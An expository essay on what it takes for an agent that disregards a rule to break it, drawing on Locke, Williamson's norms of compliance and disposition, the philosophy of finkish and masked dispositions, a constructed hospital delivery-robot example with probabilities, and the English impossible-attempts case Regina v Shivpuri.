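# When an agent that disregards a rule actually breaks it: dispositions, capabilities and circumstances

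## What it takes for an ignored rule to be broken

An agent disregards a rule when it gives the rule no weight in deciding what to do. Whether it then breaks the rule depends on what else it wants, what it is able to do and its circumstances. This matters to anyone who has to judge an agent by its record, because a person or machine that disregards a rule can go years without breaking it, and a breach can come from someone who takes the rule seriously.

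In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while fast asleep and locked in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke held that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he chose to. Locke's example was about freedom and included no rule, but suppose a notice on the wall forbids anyone to leave before morning, and the man reads it and gives it no further thought. He is still there at dawn, so he has complied with the notice even though it played no part in his staying.

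The lock and his friend's company both kept the man in the room, and either would have been enough. If only the lock is removed, he stays for the conversation. If only the friend is gone, he tries the handle and fails, and this is the one case where Locke would say that the lock *restrains* him, because it stops him from doing something he wills. He walks out, and breaks the order, only when both are gone. A guard who looks in at dawn therefore finds him there in three cases out of four, though the man's opinion of the notice is the same in all four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, some commentators doubt that the man's wish to stay can be a cause of his staying, given that he could not have left. The entry replies that an outcome can have two causes at once. If that is right, the guard cannot infer from one cause that the other was absent, so he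 cannot tell from the locked door whether the man wanted to leave.

### Terms, and three attitudes to a rule

A norm, or rule, is a standard that requires, forbids or permits conduct, whether it comes from law, custom, morality or the instructions for a software agent. An agent violates, or breaches, a norm when its conduct fails to meet what the norm requires, and complies when its conduct meets the requirement, whatever its attitude or reasons. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes norms from physical limits by contrasting a red light, which only signals the driver to stop, with a concrete barrier, which stops the car. An agent can violate only rules that work like the red light.

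Capability is what an agent has the skill and physical means to do in suitable conditions. Opportunity means circumstances in which the norm applies and the agent can actually take the forbidden option. Locke's man, locked in a room, has the ability to walk out but not the opportunity. KARO, a logical framework for software agents described in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, has separate operators for "the agent has the ability to do this" and "the agent has the opportunity to do this, and doing it has such a result". Sifakis uses "capability" more broadly and counts a driving licence as one. This report does not, because a person without a licence may still be able to drive well, which is why the law forbids it.

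Disregard, the disposition to give a norm no weight, is easily confused with two other attitudes. A driver with a bleeding passenger may care about red lights but decide that the passenger matters more than this one. A bored teenager may climb a fence because a sign prohibits it.

An inequality distinguishes these cases. Let *g* be how much better the forbidden act serves the agent's other aims than the best permitted alternative does, and let *w* be the weight the agent puts on the rule itself. The agent chooses the forbidden act when *g* > *w*. For the driver, *w* is positive, and only a large *g* exceeds it. For the teenager, *w* is negative because the ban itself attracts him, so he may choose the forbidden act even when it serves his other aims slightly worse than the alternative. For an agent that disregards the rule, *w* is zero, so it breaks the rule only when its other aims give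 it a reason to, which means *g* > 0.

Penalties belong in *g*, along with the other costs. This is a little counterintuitive, since fear of a fine looks like a way of respecting the rule. But an agent can treat the fine like the price of petrol. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) gives each norm a penalty cost for the agent's planning, and *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes "norm-aware" agents that decide whether to comply by looking at how the norm fits their goals, how large the penalty is and how likely enforcement is. If goals and penalties are all that such an agent counts, its *w* is zero, and where its goals pull the other way its good behaviour lasts only as long as the enforcement does. (The same work has a category of "norm-unaware" agents, in which the norm does not figure at all. They arrive at zero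 by another road.)

One could tell the attitudes apart by repealing the rule and keeping every other incentive the same. The driver would run red lights more often, the teenager would lose interest in the fence, and the agent that disregarded the rule would not change its behavior.

### From disregard to breach

An agent that disregards a prohibition breaks it when the prohibition applies, the agent's other aims favour the forbidden act, the act is possible, and its attempt succeeds.

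*The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's book *Norm and Action* (Gifford Archives), lists six components of a command, permission or prohibition: its character, its content, its condition of application, the authority that gives it, the subjects to whom it is given and the occasion. Conduct that matches the content does not break the rule if the subject, the occasion or the condition is wrong. The rule must also be in force, since "an invalid norm cannot be violated" (*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, 2018).

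Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, use a toy case that shows the rest of the chain clearly. Three robots aim to attend to requests in six offices as soon as possible. When a robot occupies an office, a norm forbids the others to move into it. A robot can move from one office to another only if it is in the first and a corridor joins the two, however much time the move would save. In the opening round, one robot leaves its office for an empty one, and the other two break the norm by moving into the office it is leaving. Cameras cover only some of the corridors, so the monitor sees only the first robot's move and detects no violation. A clean record can therefore result from incomplete monitoring, which is outside the chain. Criado and Such's remedy is to reconstruct the unseen moves from the seen ones.

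On the last link, an agent that tries a forbidden act and fails has not broken the rule, unless the rule also forbids trying. The chain covers only breaches the agent chooses. A robot with a faulty sensor can enter an occupied office by mistake, even though none of its aims favours doing so.

### A delivery robot at a ward door

The following example is constructed, numbers included. A hospital bans its delivery robot from one ward. The robot ignores the ban, which in a machine this simple means only that the ban appears nowhere in the program that plans its route. The ban applies on every trip. On 30% of trips the quickest route runs through the ward. On those trips the ward door is open half the time, and when it is open the robot gets through 80% of the time (otherwise a trolley is in the way). The chance of a breach on any one trip is

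1 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12,

or 12%. The chance of at least one breach in ten independent trips is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, about 72%. Now lock the door, which is the simplest case of what designers of multi-agent systems call regimentation, making the forbidden act impossible. The third factor drops to zero and so does the product, for ten trips or ten thousand. The route planner has not changed by a single line.

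The same calculation can be used to infer from a robot's record whether it ignores the ban, but how much the record reveals depends on how often the robot had the chance to break the ban. Suppose the hospital's manager thinks it equally likely that she bought this robot or one that always respects the ban, and the robot then makes ten trips without a breach. The robot that ignores the ban would do this about 28% of the time and the other would do it every time, so the chance that she has the one that ignores the ban falls from 50% to about 22%. If the door was locked for all ten trips, neither robot could have broken the ban, and the chance stays at 50%. If somebody had propped the door open for all ten trips, the chance would fall to about 6%.

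A breach is more informative in this setting because, assuming no faulty sensors, it rules out the respectful robot. It does not show which other attitude the robot had, since a robot that gave the ban some weight but considered a very urgent delivery more important would leave the same log entry as one that ignored the ban.

The figure of 72% assumes that the trips are independent, but real doors tend to stay as people leave them. The chance of a clean record depends on how the trips are related, even if the chance of a breach on a single trip stays at 12% and the average number of breaches in ten trips stays at 1.2. Suppose the door is open for the whole run of ten trips or shut for the whole run, with even odds. The chance of at least one breach then drops to about 47%, because the breaches bunch together in the runs when the door is open. If instead the schedule sends exactly three trips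 in every ten past the ward, and the door and the trolley still vary from trip to trip, the chance rises to about 78%. If each run repeats one trip ten times, with the same route, door and trolley, the chance is only 12%.

The estimate for a single trip can also be wrong. The 50% is the chance that the door is open *when the route favours the ward*. If staff prop the door open during the busy hours, and the ward is also the quickest way through at those times, a manager who uses the door's average over the whole day will get too low an answer. These probabilities can also change over time. A planner that learns from blocked trips might stop choosing the ward without taking the ban into account.

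### Why duties work the other way

By Criado and Such's definitions, an agent violates a prohibition by performing the forbidden action and an obligation by not performing the required one. Suppose the ban is replaced with a duty to carry medicine into the ward on every trip, and the robot ignores the duty as it did the ban. It now complies only when the route, the door and the trolley happen to bring it in with medicine, which is on 12% of trips, and it violates the duty on the other 88%. If the door is locked, it violates the duty on every trip, whereas it would never have violated the ban.

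So an agent that ignores a rule will, by default, comply with it if it is a ban and break it if it is a duty. Being unable to act protects an agent from breaking a ban, but can be enough on its own to make it fail a duty. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms* counts a duty as violated once the time allowed for the action has run out without it, so even a robot with a flat battery can violate one.

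Philosophers disagree about whether failing to follow a rule through inability *should* count as breaking it. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) considers doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but do not know how. On its account, the doctors still have the duty and fail to fulfil it, but they have an excuse. In the Gifford Archives' *Norms and Existence*, a later chapter of the same book, von Wright took the principle that "ought" entails "can" to mean that a command exists only if its subject can do the kind of thing it demands. In his example, an officer orders a soldier to swim across a river, and the soldier proves that he cannot swim. A court may punish the soldier for something else, such as not having learnt to swim when his training required it, but he cannot have disobeyed the order, because "there is 'room' for disobedience only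 where obedience is possible".

The "can" in von Wright's principle refers to general ability. A strong swimmer who is tied to a tree still has that ability, so the order binds him and he fails to carry it out. Von Wright pointed out that if the principle required success on the occasion, every failed attempt to obey would cancel the order, which nobody wants. By the same reasoning, the notice in the locked room binds Locke's man, because he has the general ability to walk out of rooms. Von Wright acknowledged that adopting the principle is a decision about how to shape the concept of a norm, and that no experiment or proof could settle it. If one defines violation by conduct alone, as above, the soldier who cannot swim does violate the order, and whether he deserves blame is a separate question.

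### Whether the lock changes the disposition

The locked-out robot still seems disposed to enter the ward. A disposition is what an agent or a thing would tend to do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to define dispositions precisely. The obvious proposal is the simple conditional analysis. David Lewis (1997) states it roughly as follows in *Finkish Dispositions*: a thing is disposed at a given time to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response were it to undergo the stimulus at that time. A glass, for example, is fragile if it would break when struck. For the robot, the stimulus is a delivery whose quickest route crosses the ward, and the response is entering the ward.

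The robot would not go in with the door locked, so the analysis implies that it has no disposition to enter and that the locksmith removed that disposition by working on the door. Mark Johnston raised a similar difficulty in 1992. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), someone wraps a fragile glass in packing material. The glass would not break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever. The packing *masks* the disposition, which persists but does not show, and the lock masks the robot's disposition to enter in the same way.

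C. B. Martin's counterexample, which philosophers discussed for decades before he published it in 1994, works differently. A dead wire is connected to a device, the "electro-fink", that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if the wire were touched, so the simple analysis wrongly counts the wire as live all along. A reversed device makes a live wire go dead at the moment of contact, so the analysis wrongly counts that wire as dead all along. Dispositions that vanish when put to the test are called "finkish". Lewis thought the case less exotic than it sounds, because a fast circuit-breaker could serve as the reversed device, provided the effect in question is a current that lasts long enough to kill someone.

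Finks are a bigger problem than masks for anyone who tests rule-following by experiment. In another constructed example, a supervisory program detects the robot turning towards the ward and instantly loads a route planner that includes the ban. The robot then keeps out in every trial at the open door, even though the ban had no influence on it until the trial began. A program that deleted the ban at the same moment would make a law-abiding robot fail every trial. An inspector who opened the door and watched would misjudge both robots, whereas she could at least see and remove a mask such as a lock.

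Lewis revised the analysis to hold the object's inner make-up fixed. On his account, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the blow, would cause it to break if it were struck and kept that property for long enough. For the robot, the test is what would happen if the original planner stayed in place. This deals with finks but helps less with masks, as the encyclopedia entry explains, because the wrapped glass keeps all its inner structure and still does not break. Lewis answered by building the exception into the stimulus, so that a poison, strictly, is disposed to kill if taken *without its antidote*. He suspected that the choice between this description and talk of masking might be "only a difference between styles of book-keeping".

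Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis. In their view, the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. This implies that two glasses alike in every internal detail can differ in their dispositions because one of them is in a box, which Lewis was unwilling to accept. Most philosophers now reject the simple analysis, according to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, though Alan Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, declines to prejudge whether Martin's wire is a counterexample. The verdict matters little for the robot, because everyone can agree that it would enter if the door were open and that it will not enter while the door is locked. "Masked" is a convenient word for that pair of facts, and using it makes clear that locking the door changed the door, not the robot.

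A later proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman fits the robot's percentages better than any of these. They say that a thing has a disposition when it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of the stimulus, so dispositions can come in degrees. The robot enters in 40% of the cases where its route favours the ward. But a percentage for a disposition means little unless we know which cases were counted. The robot's would be 80% if the cases with shut doors were left out, and zero if only those with locked doors were counted.

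### General and specific ability

Ability splits in a similar way, into general and specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has the *specific* ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the *general* one. On one view the entry describes, specific ability is general ability plus something else, such as an opportunity. This matches the terms used here, since capability is general ability, and an agent that also has the opportunity has the specific ability to break the rule.

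On the standard conditional analysis of ability, someone can do a thing if she would do it were she to try. This implies that Locke's man cannot leave the room, which is correct about his specific ability but doesn't address his general ability. Alfred Mele distinguishes a thin sense of "able", in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one, from a sense that requires control. An agent that is able to break a rule only in the thin sense can still break it by accident, but a planned breach requires something closer to control.

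The distinction matters most for how long a clean record is likely to last. Suppose two robots that ignore the ban have never entered the ward, one because the door is locked and the other because it has no wheels. Neither has the specific ability to go in. If a nurse unlocks the door and leaves it open, the robot with wheels will probably enter within a few trips, but the other still can't enter until someone fits it with wheels.

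## A library rule: complying, and being disposed to comply

The robot behind the locked door and the robot without wheels both comply with the ward ban, as fully as a robot that respects it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson reaches the same verdict about his own example, the rule "No dancing in the library", in *Non-Modal Normativity and Norms of Belief*. This verdict may seem to give the two robots too much credit. In other work, Williamson addresses this concern through separate norms about how an agent is disposed to act.

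### What compliance requires

Williamson states the condition for a subject *S*, a time *t* and a possible world *w*, meaning one complete way that things could be:

At time *t* in world *w*, *S* complies with the rule exactly when *S* is not then dancing in the library.

Violating the rule means not complying with it, so *S* violates it when *S* is dancing in the library at that time in that world. To apply this condition, a librarian needs to know only where a visitor is and whether she is dancing. The verdict does not depend on whether she has read the rule, what she thinks of it or whether she is able to dance.

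The condition applies to one subject at a time, so Alexandria, working at her desk, complies even while Jane dances obsessively between the shelves. The reference to a world extends the condition to imagined cases, but the librarian never has to compare worlds. Williamson calls compliance "non-modal" because it depends on what the visitor does, not on what she might have done.

The condition is very easy to meet. A surgeon operating on another continent meets it. A student who spends two hours a week in the library, dancing the whole time, meets it during the other 166 hours, which is about 99% of her week. As with the robot's percentages, the figure depends on which hours one counts. Her rate of compliance is zero in the two hours when she had the opportunity to break the rule.

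Ability can still matter when a rule's content refers to it. Williamson's example is "Make as little noise as possible!" A visitor with a squeaky wheelchair may comply with this rule while making more noise than a visitor in soft shoes who violates it by humming. Violations of other rules are hard to attribute to one person or one moment. If an office requires at least one member of staff on the mezzanine at all times and everybody goes to lunch, there is a violation, but perhaps no particular employee has committed it. Williamson suggests that the staff violate the rule collectively.

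### Why permissibility shifts

Alexandria is at her desk. It is natural to say that she may not dance, because she is in the library, but that she may leave the library and dance. If she may leave and dance, though, it seems to follow that she may dance, which contradicts the first judgment.

The conflict arises because the two questions bring different possibilities into consideration, not because they concern different times. Williamson supposes that loud music will start at noon, in two minutes, and that Alexandria needs less than two minutes to get outside, so both questions can be about a dance that starts at noon. On his definition, an act is permissible for someone if she performs it in at least one *relevant* case in which she complies with the rule. People who ask whether Alexandria may dance usually take it as fixed that she stays where she is, and she doesn't both dance and comply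 in any of those cases. Asking whether she may leave and dance brings in cases where she walks out first, and in some of those she does both. Once those cases are included, the answer to the original question is also yes, perhaps with the reminder that she must leave first.

The "can" of ability varies in the same way, as Williamson notes in passing. The hospital robot could not have entered the ward if we hold fixed that the door was locked, but it could have if we allow that somebody might have opened it. Two inspectors who agree about everything the robot did can therefore disagree about whether it could have entered, but not about whether it complied. This is a good reason to settle compliance first, and to say what is held fixed before discussing what an agent could or might have done.

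### Three norms and four visitors

Williamson's essay "Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios" derives two further norms from any norm. Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, explains them with promises. One ought to keep one's promises, and one also ought to be disposed to keep them, because people with that disposition keep their promises in a wide range of circumstances. A person who lacks the disposition ought at least to act as a promise-keeper would.

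Williamson calls these the primary, secondary and tertiary norms. This report calls the secondary norm the *disposition norm* and the tertiary norm the *imitation norm*. For the library, the disposition norm is to be generally disposed to comply with the ban on dancing, and the imitation norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do in the same situation. Anyone who satisfies the disposition norm also satisfies the imitation norm, since whatever she does is something that a person with the disposition does. Apart from that, an agent can satisfy any of the three norms and fail the others.

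Williamson also uses the imitation norm to explain excuses. Someone who violates the primary norm but does what a well-disposed person would have done has an excuse, which makes her "blameless but not justified".

Four hypothetical visitors come to a library that forbids dancing. Nora dances wherever she hears music, but tonight she hears none and reads until closing time. Paul is permanently paralysed from the neck down, thinks the rule is absurd and gives it no weight. Mina is careful to follow library rules, but a prankster has hung a "Dance studio" sign on an empty annexe of the library, so she goes in and dances. Karl knows the rule and knows he is in the library, but he dances whenever he feels like it, and he dances today.

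| Visitor | Complies with the library rule? | Disposed to comply? | Does what a well-disposed visitor would do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, who hears no music | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paul, who cannot dance | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "disposed" | Yes |
| Mina, who is misled | No | Yes | Yes, so she has an excuse |
| Karl, who dances knowingly | No | No | No |

Nora complies by luck. An analogy in Williamson's *Epistemological Ambivalence* fits her case. Lightning strikes a communication line and scrambles the signal, then strikes again and happens to restore the sender's pattern. The right signal arrives, but all of it is noise, and the line is not working well. Williamson distinguishes a local failure, in one particular signal, from a global failure, in a system prone to bad signals, and either can occur without the other. Nora's failure is only global, while Mina's is only local.

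Paul is harder to classify. He will never dance in a library, so he is "the sort of person who complies", in Williamson's phrase, if that is only a prediction about his behaviour. Lewis's test for dispositions gives the same result, because it holds the agent's inner make-up fixed and Paul's paralysis is part of that make-up. Yet he disregards the rule as completely as Karl does. To count him as badly disposed, we have to ask what he would choose if he had the choice. So an agent can be disposed to comply, in the sense of tending to behave that way, and still disregard the rule.

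*Explaining Norms*, a book reviewed in *Norms, Attitudes and Compliance* (Galoob and Hill, 2015), distinguishes *following* a norm from *conforming* to it. A follower does what the norm requires and justifies this by the fact that the norm requires it. A conformer does the same thing "because of other considerations associated with the norm". A reader who sits still for fear of losing her library card conforms. Nora's record would be as clean as a follower's or a conformer's, but taken literally, neither definition covers her, because the silence that kept her in her chair had nothing to do with the rule.

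### Blameless violation

Mina seems blameless, but it is hard to say why. In *Blame and Wrongdoing* (2017), Jessica Brown looks for a general condition under which someone is blameless for violating a norm. She sets aside cases in which a second norm overrides the first, such as leaving the dinner table early to save the Queen from terrorists, and cases in which the agent does not know the norm. In her opening example, a woman breaks a promise to collect a friend because she is blamelessly mistaken about which airport the friend is arriving at.

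Brown argues that we cannot explain why such people are blameless just by saying that they believe they are not violating the norm. In Brown's example, a teacher gives a child a dish containing peanuts, knowing that the child is allergic. If the teacher has read "peanuts" on the ingredients list and simply refuses to believe it, her belief that the dish is safe does not excuse her. Merely lacking the belief that the dish contains peanuts does not excuse her either, if the evidence is evenly balanced and she serves it anyway. Brown holds that even good evidence can be insufficient, because the teacher is still to blame if she hands over a chocolate bar that is 95% likely to contain no peanuts and the child dies.

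A case from the philosopher Frank Jackson creates the opposite problem. Jill can give her patient John one of three drugs, or nothing. Drug B would cure him partially. One of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but her evidence does not tell her which. Without treatment he will be permanently incurable. She gives him B. If she ought to give him whatever is in fact best, she knowingly violates that norm, yet almost nobody would blame her. So someone can be blameless without believing that they comply, either. Brown concludes that none of the conditions she examines works for both action and belief, though she leaves open that some other condition might.

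Jill's case matters more than Mina's to anyone reading a record. The driver with the bleeding passenger knowingly broke a rule because something else mattered more to him, whereas Jill does so out of concern for what the norm protects. The teacher's case also shows that whether an excuse is good enough depends on the stakes. Relying on a sign that is right 95% of the time may excuse a dance in the wrong room, but the same odds would not excuse serving the chocolate.

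Williamson's imitation norm handles Jill's case fairly well, because a person generally disposed to give patients the best drug would presumably also choose B when she could not tell the cure from the poison. His account works less well for people who are generally well disposed but careless on one occasion.

### When a well-disposed person lapses

Suppose that Karl, unlike the man in the table, has kept every library rule for twenty years, and today, on a whim, he dances between the shelves. One lapse in twenty years does not remove a general disposition, so he still satisfies the disposition norm. He therefore satisfies the imitation norm too, and Williamson's account gives him an excuse, but he doesn't seem to have one.

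Brown raised this objection with a case about belief, which Heil quotes. Anna and Bertrand have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport. Anna often drives the route, and it has never taken her more than an hour. She allows an hour and a half, but a freak pile-up blocks the whole town. Bertrand hardly ever drives the route. Busy flirting at his office party, he persuades himself that half an hour will be enough, though it is too little even in normal traffic. Both violate the norm, which is roughly to believe only what one knows. Williamson's account excuses both because both are generally disposed to comply with the norm, but intuitively only Anna has an excuse. Williamson himself recognized the problem, remarking that a well-disposed person may have a "blip" and "do almost anything".

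Heil repairs the account by asking about particular *ways* of complying instead of a general disposition to comply. For example, estimating a journey from long experience is a way of coming to know how long it takes, but wishful thinking is not. He supports this with the case of a mathematician who is shortsighted, mishears things and believes whatever people tell him, but is superb at proofs. When a colleague interrupts him, the mathematician mixes up two variables without noticing and ends up believing a false theorem. He has no general disposition to believe only what he knows, yet he seems to have an excuse, because he was doing what a careful prover does. In the library case, Mina keeps her excuse because reading the sign on the door before dancing is a way of complying, while Karl loses his because dancing on a whim is not.

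The repair needs an independent account of what counts as a way of complying, since otherwise we could pick whichever ways gave the answer we wanted. Heil proposes that a way of complying with the belief norm is a method that yields knowledge in normal conditions. Similarly, a way of complying with the library's rule would be a method that normally keeps people from dancing there, such as checking signs. How much this helps in harder cases depends on what is normal, and it might not help much in a building full of pranksters.

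More recently, *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (Larrauri Pertierra, 2026) defends Williamson's account against the complaint that its category of excuse is too coarse to separate the different ways in which a belief can be good or bad. Larrauri Pertierra argues that a modified version of the account can draw these distinctions. But excuse was supposed to explain why beliefs that fall short of knowledge can seem justified, and a careless modification could leave it unable to do so. Larrauri Pertierra therefore preserves a principle about excuse on which that explanation relies.

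### Doing what the disposed would do, or acting from the disposition

Another response is to rewrite the imitation norm. The dispute starts from a case in Williamson's *Ambiguous Rationality* (2017). Innocent, an excellent mathematician, is doing a calculation while a "brain-scrambler" occasionally alters her short-term memory. She announces with full confidence that 179 both is and is not prime. In Williamson's view, the device only masks her disposition to believe what the evidence supports, as bubble wrap masks the fragility of a vase. Any other competent calculator would make the same errors under the same interference. So she believes what a well-disposed thinker would believe in her situation, even though no evidence could support a contradiction. In his essay on excuses, Williamson used a case of this kind to argue that a belief can satisfy the imitation norm without being justified.

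Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that Williamson has stated the norm too roughly. A pianist may learn by asking how Horowitz would play a piece by Chopin, but only if she ignores the possibility that he would be crippled by stage fright. She cares what he would do because his playing normally *manifests* his skill. Likewise, what a well-disposed agent would do is a useful guide only when she manifests her disposition. Dykstra therefore restates the norm as a requirement to manifest a disposition to comply. The scrambled mathematician fails to meet it because the device masks her disposition, so her case no longer shows that an agent can satisfy the norm without being justified. Dykstra concludes only that Williamson needs another argument, and does not claim to have proved that satisfying the norm is enough for justification. Mueller (2021), in *Two Questions, One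 Answer*, had made a parallel proposal about Williamson's account of rational belief.

Dykstra's version changes the last column of the library table. Nora's answer changes from "yes" to "no" because her sitting still does not manifest any disposition to comply. Paul's changes to "no" for the same reason, at least if his paralysis does not count as such a disposition. Mina's answer stays "yes", provided she relied on the sign and would have stayed still without it. For the man with twenty good years behind him, the answer for today's dance is "no", a result that Williamson's version could not produce.

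This looks like the better norm for judging people, but it is harder to apply. If a librarian knows what Nora was told and what she could hear, he can check whether she did what a well-disposed visitor would do. But to know whether she manifested a disposition to comply, he has to know what caused her to sit still, and he can't learn that by watching her read.

### Whether a bad disposition is itself a breach

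Nora has not broken the library rule, but on Williamson's scheme she has violated another norm, that of being disposed to comply with it. One could object that calling this a violation only predicts her behavior, since the rule is meant to keep readers quiet and her disposition matters because she may play music tomorrow.

An example in Williamson's *Epistemological Ambivalence* sharpens the objection and also suggests a reply. The norm is to water the plants if and only if they need it, and from this derives a second norm, to water them if there is good evidence that they need it. Somebody who waters them at the right times but against the evidence does the plants no harm, and for the plants only the original norm matters. The gardener has still done something wrong, however, and Williamson holds that this failure counts in its own right. He denies that it is merely a sign of a bad disposition,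 since a gardener with a good disposition can be lazy on a particular day. He also warns against letting the derived norm replace the original. That would ignore what matters for the plants and start a regress, because by the same reasoning evidence about one's evidence would then replace the evidence.

The disposition norm has a clear purpose in Nora's case, but Paul's case makes it hard to treat a disposition as a fault in itself. The argument for the norm was that good dispositions lead to compliance in a wide range of circumstances. Paul, however, will never be in circumstances where he dances in a library, whatever he thinks of the rule. If his contempt for the rule is a fault, there must be another reason, perhaps that he owes the other readers respect.

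A bad disposition can even keep an agent within a rule. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has described "unreasonable knowledge", which Williamson explains as a case where bad general habits of belief produce a good result on one occasion. In his example, a mathematician has found a valid proof, but distinguished colleagues wrongly tell her that it contains a fallacy. She keeps her knowledge of the theorem because she tends to ignore qualified critics. Similarly, suppose a prankster puts up a forged notice in the library saying that the director has suspended the rule and that all readers must dance at noon. The conscientious readers dance, which violates the rule, though they have an excuse. One reader complies with the rule by staying in her chair, because she never pays attention to notices.

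Disregarding some rules may be enough to break them. *Explaining Norms* accepts that moral and social norms can govern how people deliberate, but says it would be odd for laws to make demands on attitudes. Galoob and Hill disagree, citing fiduciary duties, which bind someone such as a trustee who manages another person's affairs. They think these duties govern deliberation as well as behaviour. If they are right, a trustee who makes the correct investment without considering the beneficiary's interests may already be in breach. "No dancing in the library" makes no demand on deliberation, so Nora's indifference to it is at most a reason for the librarian to seat her away from the loudspeaker.

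A fifth visitor fits none of the rows in the table. She dances to annoy the librarian, thinking she is in the reading room, but she has walked into the ballroom next door by mistake. She complies with the library rule, since she is not in the library, but she violates the imitation norm, because a well-disposed visitor who believed she was in the library would have kept still. She would have broken the library rule if she had been in the reading room, and in criminal law a mistake of that kind does not always save a person from punishment for the attempt.

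## The smuggler whose packet was harmless: the law on impossible attempts

The dancer who mistook the ballroom for the reading room has a counterpart in English case law. While a Mr Shivpuri was visiting India, a man called Desai offered him £1,000 to receive a suitcase in England and pass on the packages of drugs inside it. A courier brought the suitcase to Cambridge. On 30 November 1982 Shivpuri carried one package to Southall station, and officers arrested him outside with the man he had come to meet. He confessed to receiving and distributing smuggled drugs, which he took to be either heroin or cannabis. Analysis then showed that the powder was snuff or something equally harmless, according to the House of Lords' final judgment, *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986).

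Carrying snuff does not break a ban on importing drugs, so prosecutors charged Shivpuri with attempting to deal in heroin and attempting to harbour it, with intent to evade the ban. He told the jury that he had tested the powder and knew it was harmless. If so, he had not intended to deal in drugs, but the jury did not believe him and convicted him in February 1984. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions but asked the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, whether someone can be guilty of attempting an offence that the facts made impossible.

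### How English law changed its mind

Thirteen years earlier, in a case about corned beef, the answer had been no. In 1971 thieves took a large quantity of it from a firm in Liverpool, and police stopped the overloaded van carrying it south. They hid two officers inside, put a third in disguise beside the driver and let the van go on. At a service area on the M1, a man named Smith met the van and directed it towards London. Legally, goods stop being "stolen" once they return to lawful custody, and the prosecution conceded that this had happened when the police took over the van. Smith was therefore charged with attempting to handle stolen goods, not with handling them.

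In *Haughton v Smith* (1973), the House of Lords held that Smith was not guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods. Lord Reid argued that Parliament had banned handling stolen goods but not what Smith did, so there was no crime for him to be attempting. Reid imagined a man who stabs a corpse, believing it to be his sleeping enemy, and thought it absurd to call this attempted murder. He conceded that the man might deserve as much punishment as a real would-be murderer, but thought that convicting him would punish only a guilty intention.

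Lord Reid also raised a problem about degrees of belief. Suppose a man marries a woman whose husband disappeared some time ago and is in fact dead. The bridegroom may think it highly probable, quite likely or only slightly possible that the husband is alive. If a mistaken belief can turn a lawful wedding into attempted bigamy, how strong must the belief be? This question did not arise in Shivpuri's case, because he had no doubt that he was carrying drugs of some kind.

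Parliament replaced the judges' rules with the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. Under section 1(1), a person is guilty of an attempt if, "with intent to commit an offence", he does something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. Section 1(2) adds that he may be guilty even if the facts make the offence impossible. Under section 1(3), a person whose intention would count as criminal only if the facts were as he believed is still treated as intending to commit the offence.

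A Mrs Ryan bought a cheap video recorder that she believed was stolen, but the courts had to assume that it was not. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), a majority of the House of Lords acquitted her of attempting to handle stolen goods, holding that criminal intent alone could not turn an innocent act into an attempt. Lord Bridge, who gave one of the two main opinions, worried about a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand while meaning to steal someone else's. He thought that only the mind is guilty in such cases, whereas a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket commits a guilty act.

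A year later Lord Bridge heard Shivpuri's appeal and decided that his own earlier view had been wrong. He began by applying the words of the Act without regard to earlier cases. Shivpuri plainly intended to receive, store and pass on packages of heroin or cannabis that he knew to be smuggled. He had kept the packages and gone to the station to hand one over. Lord Bridge held that it was enough for these acts to be more than preparatory to the offence Shivpuri had in mind. They could not bring him closer to an actual drugs offence, because there were no drugs. If the Act required that they did, nobody could be guilty of attempting the impossible, and section 1(2) would be pointless.

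Lord Bridge then tried to find a way to keep the *Ryan* decision but could not. His earlier distinction between innocent and guilty acts failed because every unsuccessful attempt is innocent if one ignores what the person intended. A man who stabs his own bolster commits no crime if he knows what it is, but he is attempting murder if he thinks it is his enemy. The House of Lords therefore overruled *Anderton v Ryan* and dismissed Shivpuri's appeal. Lord Bridge saw no unfairness to people who had relied on the earlier ruling, since nobody could have relied on it while believing that they were acting innocently.

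### Whether indifference is enough

The judges still disagreed on one point, which bears directly on disregard. Lord Hailsham, the Lord Chancellor, agreed with overruling the Ryan decision but thought he could have upheld Shivpuri's conviction without doing so. He reasoned that Shivpuri's whole purpose was to get prohibited goods past customs, whereas Mrs Ryan only wanted a bargain, and her belief that the recorder was stolen was not part of her intention.

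Mrs Ryan looks like someone who simply disregarded the ban on stolen goods, since she would have bought the recorder at that price even if the ban had been repealed and her other incentives had stayed the same. Lord Bridge answered that such indifference would not have helped her if the recorder *had* been stolen, because she would still have been guilty of the full offence. Section 1(3) requires a court to judge her intention as if her beliefs were true, so her indifference cannot excuse the attempt either. On his reading, which prevailed, an English court can convict people who merely disregard a rule as well as those who set out to defeat it.

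Shivpuri's conviction also does not show what his attitude to the drug laws was. He would have been convicted whether he had no respect for them or had some real respect that the £1,000 outweighed.

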